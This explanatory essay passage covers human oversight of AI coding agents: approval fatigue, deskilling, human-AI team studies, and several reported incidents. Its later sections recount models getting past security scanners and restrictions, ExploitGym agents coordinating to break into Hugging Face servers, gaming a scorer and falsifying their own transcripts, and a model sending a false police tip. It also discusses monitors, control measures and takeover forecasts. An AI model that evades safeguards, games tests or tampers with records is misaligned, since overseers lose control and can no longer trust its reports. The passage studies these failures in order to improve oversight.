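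Sharma and colleagues do suggest how the two could be connected. Before people have to compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with people who use AI. If those users let the AI's judgements replace their own and still outperform everyone else, more of the world's important work will reflect values that nobody chose. The study didn't test whether this is happening.

### Evidence from jobs

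Employment figures seem more directly relevant to the economic part of the argument, but the results are mixed. The Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

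Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

The three findings may be less contradictory than they seem. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, young people will notice the change first, and total employment may hardly move for years. But a weak economy can also reduce hiring of beginners first, so a fall in youth hiring doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

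Even perfect job figures would measure influence poorly. The imaginary software department still employed all 100 people at stage 5, when they only watched dashboards and AI set the goals, so its employment record would show no change. Job figures could also overstate the loss of influence, since people who stop working may keep their savings and their votes. Pay can mislead too, because in the paper's model it rises before it collapses.

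Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures. Statisticians could report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and track how much of the most widely read or watched material people create. For the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how complex new laws are, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them, and how well elections and other democratic processes still influence policy. Anthropic's finding that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions is a measure of this kind, but it covers only one product, used mostly for one kind of work.

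## Whether the remaining humans catch mistakes

Users who make most of the planning decisions can still miss an agent's mistakes. Iterative deployment works only if somebody notices the failures, and the replacement argument depends on the remaining staff correcting a bad replacement. The critics' case is stronger if people stop noticing problems while they are still officially in charge.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people the rest, which was mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Experiments had already shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making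 operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard too. Operators lose skills they don't use, and they have to step in when something unusual is happening and they need more skill than normal. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get that feel, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time.

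Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". Safety drivers in automated cars and programmers who have to approve an agent's commands have similar jobs.

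### The test with 1,053 people

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running most commands. Anthropic wanted to hand most of these approvals to a separate Claude model that reads a command and blocks it if it looks risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing this model's checks with user approval.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it did nothing, but the vendor recorded the answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

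People blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
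| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If the insurer's agents attempted 1,000 commands like these, its engineers alone would let through about 864, the check alone about 110, and the two together about 104.

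The testers added so little partly because they caught few commands overall, but they also did worse on the commands that the check missed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Overlapping errors are a problem for teams of people and AI as well as for panels of AI reviewers. On real forecasting questions, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models didn't meet the conditions for a person and a model to do better together than either alone. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

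The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, so 13.6% may be too high for a long day's work.

The experiment has limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting real projects might pay more attention. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to justify a decision about it. Clearly dangerous commands are also probably the easiest kind for an automated check to catch.

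The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users can judge better than the check what they agreed to, so a check that referred only such doubtful cases to people might make better use of them than the experiment did.

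Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### A test in which people did better

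People caught far more in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

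The difference from 13.6% fits Bainbridge's account. More than a third of the assistant's actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also finished in about 11 minutes on average and read plain descriptions of what each action would do. People seem to catch mistakes better when the mistakes are frequent and easy to understand.

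A second group had help from a model, which approved eight routine actions itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

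### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove the approval fatigue Osmani describes, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is better evidence.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure. A manager who took it as proof that the agent was trustworthy could move to the next stage for the wrong reason.

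Even an alert reviewer may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do (a few involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

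*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions are separate jobs, because an action may leave no trace in the finished code. The insurer's agent could delete a customer database while building a perfect web page, and an engineer who read only the page's code would not see the deletion.

Many users have stopped reviewing commands. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run unchecked.

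On 14 August 2026, the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

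That advice is compatible with the company's finding that people catch little, because reading a few important requests carefully is a different task from clicking through hundreds. But users have to know which requests are important, and people who seldom review anything get out of practice.

The check also does little to address critics' worry about hidden misalignment. Anthropic tuned it to catch honest mistakes and agents that are too eager to help. It isn't given the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. But the check is itself a Claude model, so it might share any hidden fault in the agent.

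### Steering instead of approving

People pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan comes at a natural pause and concerns something the user has opinions about. Many of the rejections are probably about preferences, such as which software library to use. So people seem to read plans, but we can't tell from the rejection rate whether they would recognise a dangerous one.

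Experienced users also supervise differently from beginners. In the February 2026 study that introduced the deployment overhang, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the work Claude does from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for moments when they need to step in.

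This may be a better use of attention, but the figures don't show how many dangerous actions it prevents. People most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late, because an agent can delete a folder before anyone reacts.

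Humans are less often involved when agents work on harder tasks. Among agent actions taken through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but a model that was confidently wrong or misaligned would be less likely to ask.

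The same study gives a sense of the size of the deployment overhang. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Meanwhile, METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

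The two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, and its tests have no interruptions or real-world consequences. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that users give models much less freedom than the models can handle. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI have made similar arguments. All three have an interest in people using AI more.

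Users give models less autonomy than they could handle. Some of this overhang is sensible caution, because a model that completes half of its five-hour tasks fails at the other half. A new default setting can close the gap for many users in the same week, but their ability to supervise the model doesn't improve as quickly.

### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant would rely on skills they had gained by running it by hand, and that the next generation would lack them. The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

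The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured whether using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

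That fall is serious if the software caused it, since the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer procedures. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and three months is short enough that a change in the mix of patients could have affected the result.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

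| Procedures in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the AI. But the results don't rule out a modest loss, because a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors would be within the margin of error.

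Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies disagree because they measured doctors' unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline in unaided detection may therefore be temporary. That is reassuring for a hospital that might switch the software off, but less so for gradual substitution, in which people keep using AI and have to cope when it suddenly fails. The Polish study is closer to that situation, but even there the evidence is mixed, because a three-year study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced.

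Beginners may even learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though six people are too few to settle the matter.

All these doctors were still performing every procedure themselves, with AI pointing things out. Programmers at stage 3 no longer write most of the code, so they get much less practice. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that the greater loss is to the organisation. AI output makes it look as if the firm still has all its old abilities, so it hires fewer beginners, and later nobody has the experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Rohde offers no new data, but the argument fits the fall in hiring of young people in some exposed occupations. A firm could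 test its staff's skills every year and still miss this problem, because the tests wouldn't show that it had hired too few beginners.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

People can help a team in other ways besides catching errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of task, it expressed each difference in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much results vary. A difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

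On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. Teams beat the people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

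Newer AI hasn't changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams did better when people and AI worked on separate parts of the task, but dividing the work may not be the cause.

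Expertise doesn't always help either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

These results suggest that as AI becomes the stronger partner at more tasks, a person with the final say will more often lower the average quality of the work. Managers will then have good evidence for removing that person. Even so, a human veto might be worth keeping if it prevented one disaster, and most of these experiments didn't test for anything like that. Anthropic's study came closer, and people in it approved most of the dangerous commands.

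The poor results may be partly due to how researchers run the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers afterwards. Teams beat the better partner by about 0.30 when people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, though that estimate is uncertain. They fell 0.31 short when people got explanations but no feedback. No study varied feedback on purpose, so something else could explain the difference.

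If learning to catch mistakes depends on feedback, ordinary permission requests are a poor way to learn, because a developer who approves a risky command usually hears nothing more about it unless something breaks.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also reports more encouraging results. People working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had by themselves, even on questions GPT-4o couldn't solve alone, so they must have been doing more than copying its answers. But the study used older models, and a stronger AI leaves less for a person to add.

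### What might keep people alert

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) sum up the problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer" and add that it could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed the full cycle.

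They propose six groups of remedies and recommend using several together.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Useful friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's; consequential actions need extra confirmation |
| Better-designed decisions | Clear limits on what agents may do alone; related actions reviewed as a batch; automated checks first |
| Monitoring the reviewers | Planted errors; records of whether approvals are getting faster |
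| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in noticing one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers who don't benefit from an approval and have no output targets |

The evidence for these ideas is uneven. The strongest direct test is Anthropic's experiment on automated checks. Researchers have also tried some kinds of friction with AI that gives advice, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying on AI too much. The colonoscopy studies provide indirect evidence about working without AI. Mitchell and colleagues report no trials of breaks, rotation or role changes with AI agents. Two of their monitoring ideas are new and untested. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewer gets tired.

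One way of setting limits in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action every time, forbid it, or make the assistant ask first. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything.

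Overall, the rule-writers blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They also faced fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, so cutting the number of interruptions wasn't enough to make people choose more carefully. Yan added later recruits only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized. The result may still be a warning for the insurer, whose stage 4 relies on people listing exceptions in advance.

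Planted errors look promising because they measure how many mistakes people catch. Anthropic's experiment planted one command per session, and a firm could do the same with its own staff. If each of the insurer's 80 engineers got one harmless fake request a week, the firm would have 80 results a week and would soon know whether its engineers were catching 14% of the fakes or 60%. It could also tell engineers straight away whether they had caught the fake, giving them feedback that ordinary approvals lack.

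Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. This matters less if everyone knows some requests are tests, but engineers might then learn to spot the tests rather than the dangers, much as AI models can learn to spot tests.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The systems that least often need a person may require the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. A firm that adopted AI to save money may be reluctant to pay for this training while everything seems to be going well.

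## What AI companies learned from staged deployment

People will miss some of an AI system's mistakes, but a company can still become safer by learning from the ones it finds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described several of their own models' failures in enough detail to check whether the four conditions for learning held: people noticed the failure, the failure was survivable, the lesson applied at the next stage, and there was time to act on it.

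Most of these failures happened inside the companies, during training, testing or staff use. Advocates of iterative deployment usually expect failures to appear later, as small problems for early customers. But by July 2026 OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents at once in tests that no customer would see.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's most complete success story involves a model that could work alone for very long periods. In spring 2026, the model disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company began using the model internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring.

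Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case OpenAI told it to share the results of an experiment only on the company's internal chat. The experiment came from a public competition whose instructions asked entrants to post results on a public website, and the model followed the competition's instructions instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this. In another case it looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it got past the scanner.

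OpenAI's existing tests had revealed none of this. Tests designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss such behaviour. Many safety controls also check one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Then it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. In one missed case, the model had, without a good reason, explored other machines and tried to get into some belonging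 to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

People noticed the failures, and there was time to act because OpenAI could stop using the model. The failures were also survivable, though not entirely reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other entrants had already seen the method in it and used it to set a series of records. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, and its release harmed nobody. If the post had contained a customer's private data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

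There is less evidence that the lessons carried over. The replays used tasks that had already gone wrong, where the repairs were most likely to work, and the limited use lasted only a few weeks.

OpenAI says the experience reaffirms the value of iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and a company needs cautious early use to find what the tests miss. A critic can treat the same fact as evidence against iterative deployment, since tests that missed these failures could miss worse ones, and limited use protects people only while the model can't do much harm from inside the company. New tests built from old incidents also closely resemble the patches in Karnofsky's story, where the number of known incidents falls whether or not the systems have improved. OpenAI warns that on longer tasks, missed failures "may carry greater consequences".

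OpenAI's method worked on a model that did not try to hide what it was doing. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected suspicious activity on its own network to a break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

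The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

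The test's developers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon had answers, but believed that an automated scorer would reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

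OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both show that warning signs had been building up for weeks before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July incident don't know how significant this is |
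| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the message board | On-call staff decide the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service | Security staff rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | None |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | None |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI stops the tests and traces the attack |

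OpenAI had about six weeks between the first observation and the attack, which was enough time to act. But the people who saw the behaviour and those who could have stopped the tests didn't combine what they knew. Such behaviour was already known. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by breaking out of test environments. OpenAI was one of four companies that supplied models and information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

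The lesson from the repair in early July, for example, was too narrow to carry over. Security staff fixed the failed service, which also happened to wipe the agents' message board. But the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to cooperate, and within three days they had built a new board.

OpenAI had also failed to apply what it learned from the long-running model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards OpenAI had described in its July account, including monitoring for agents that leave their test environment, were off during ExploitGym. The company removed them because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and the safeguards might have limited them. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use.

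The models also learned from each stage. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and some received rewards for answers they reached in forbidden ways. OpenAI says this may have strengthened the behaviour that led to the attack.

In this incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of agents with the same misalignment but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Whether or not this forecast is right, the damage seems to have stayed small because the agents' abilities and aims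 were limited, not because of OpenAI's safeguards, which failed to stop them for over a week.

The incident partly bears out Barak's expectation that people would see larger and larger failures before a catastrophe. The agents were clumsy, got in one another's way and wrote down their plans. The incident also bears out Barak's warning that people might explain the failures away. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, agreed but thought it "might be the last one we get". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly an ordinary engineering matter. The outside researchers also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

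### What the investigators could see

METR researchers Wijk and Cotra and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice to deal with limitations in the data. Most of the transcripts were still missing a small amount of activity, and some appeared to be cut off early.

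OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which focused on 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. It also didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation therefore gives a detailed account of what the agents did, but little evidence of whether OpenAI has learned the right lessons.

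The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught these agents making errors and write that they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The investigation is a real example of the problem that AI checkers can share the faults of the systems they check.

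Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but a subtler one would have been harder to find. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. If agents get better at tampering, companies may lose the records they need to learn from failures.

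In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US board that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies won't agree to it.

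### Pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted the jobs one by one as it found safe ways to run them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further measures on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. It admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new rules required monitoring for all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to pause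 the activity.

These measures were soon tested when, on 20 September, an agent in a training exercise gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

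In July, the alert that exposed the attack came 11 days after the agents' new message board appeared. Detection in September was about a thousand times faster. The September agent did something simpler, so the comparison makes the new system look better than it is, but this is still the best evidence in any of these cases that a lesson from one failure helped with the next.

The response improved less. If OpenAI treated the alert as critical, its own 30-minute rule called for a pause long before two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI has since built what it calls the Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and the output also stops if the Control Room itself fails. The Control Room doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to order a stop, but OpenAI's monitoring now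 stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

Safeguards like these are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, though this varied a lot. eWeek expects the safeguards to lengthen the wait between releases (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A company can justify the expense and delay to its investors more easily just after a serious incident than after a year without one.

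### A withheld release and a late discovery

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

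Supporters of staged release would hope for this outcome. OpenAI noticed the problem before any customer could use the model, and it had time to act because it controlled the decision to release. It is harder to say whether the lesson carried over to later models. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It may have been better aligned, or better at recognising the tests that its predecessor had failed.

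Anthropic discovered some of its failures much later. On 9 October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

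In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the failure was easily survivable. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

OpenAI planned one Astra model for October and released another in November. If finding a problem takes two months, a company on that schedule could release two models before it learned what had gone wrong with the first. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and came out in 2025, so a rule like OpenAI's, which requires monitoring only above a certain level of capability, would probably not have covered it.

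The false tip shows that a lesson can take months to spread through the industry. Anthropic reported that it had suspended internet access 11 weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. The false tip doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the lesson of the attack, because both happened in July.

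### What a model must pass before its next stage

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 describes what OpenAI looks for in these reviews.

| Decision | Evidence or safeguards required | Who or what can say no |
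|---|---|---|
| Keep a research run going | Isolation from the internet, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break; monitoring of all the model's output | An automatic stop if the model reaches the internet; staff who can't rule out a critical alert |
| Let staff use the model | Tests for evading restrictions; replays of real coding sessions; evidence that people can monitor the model; filters against misuse | The safety review |
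| Release it to the public | Further alignment tests; automated attacks on its safeguards; a review of alerts from staff use; outside testing of the most capable models | The safety review |

Letting staff use a model is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's internal chat and source code, and some of its infrastructure. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because, it says, alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model, OpenAI removes most of that isolation and relies much more on alignment, along with filters and monitoring. The tests before staff use therefore have to justify more trust in the model than the company had during research.

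A model's abilities also affect which requirements it must meet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the rating meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before releasing it.

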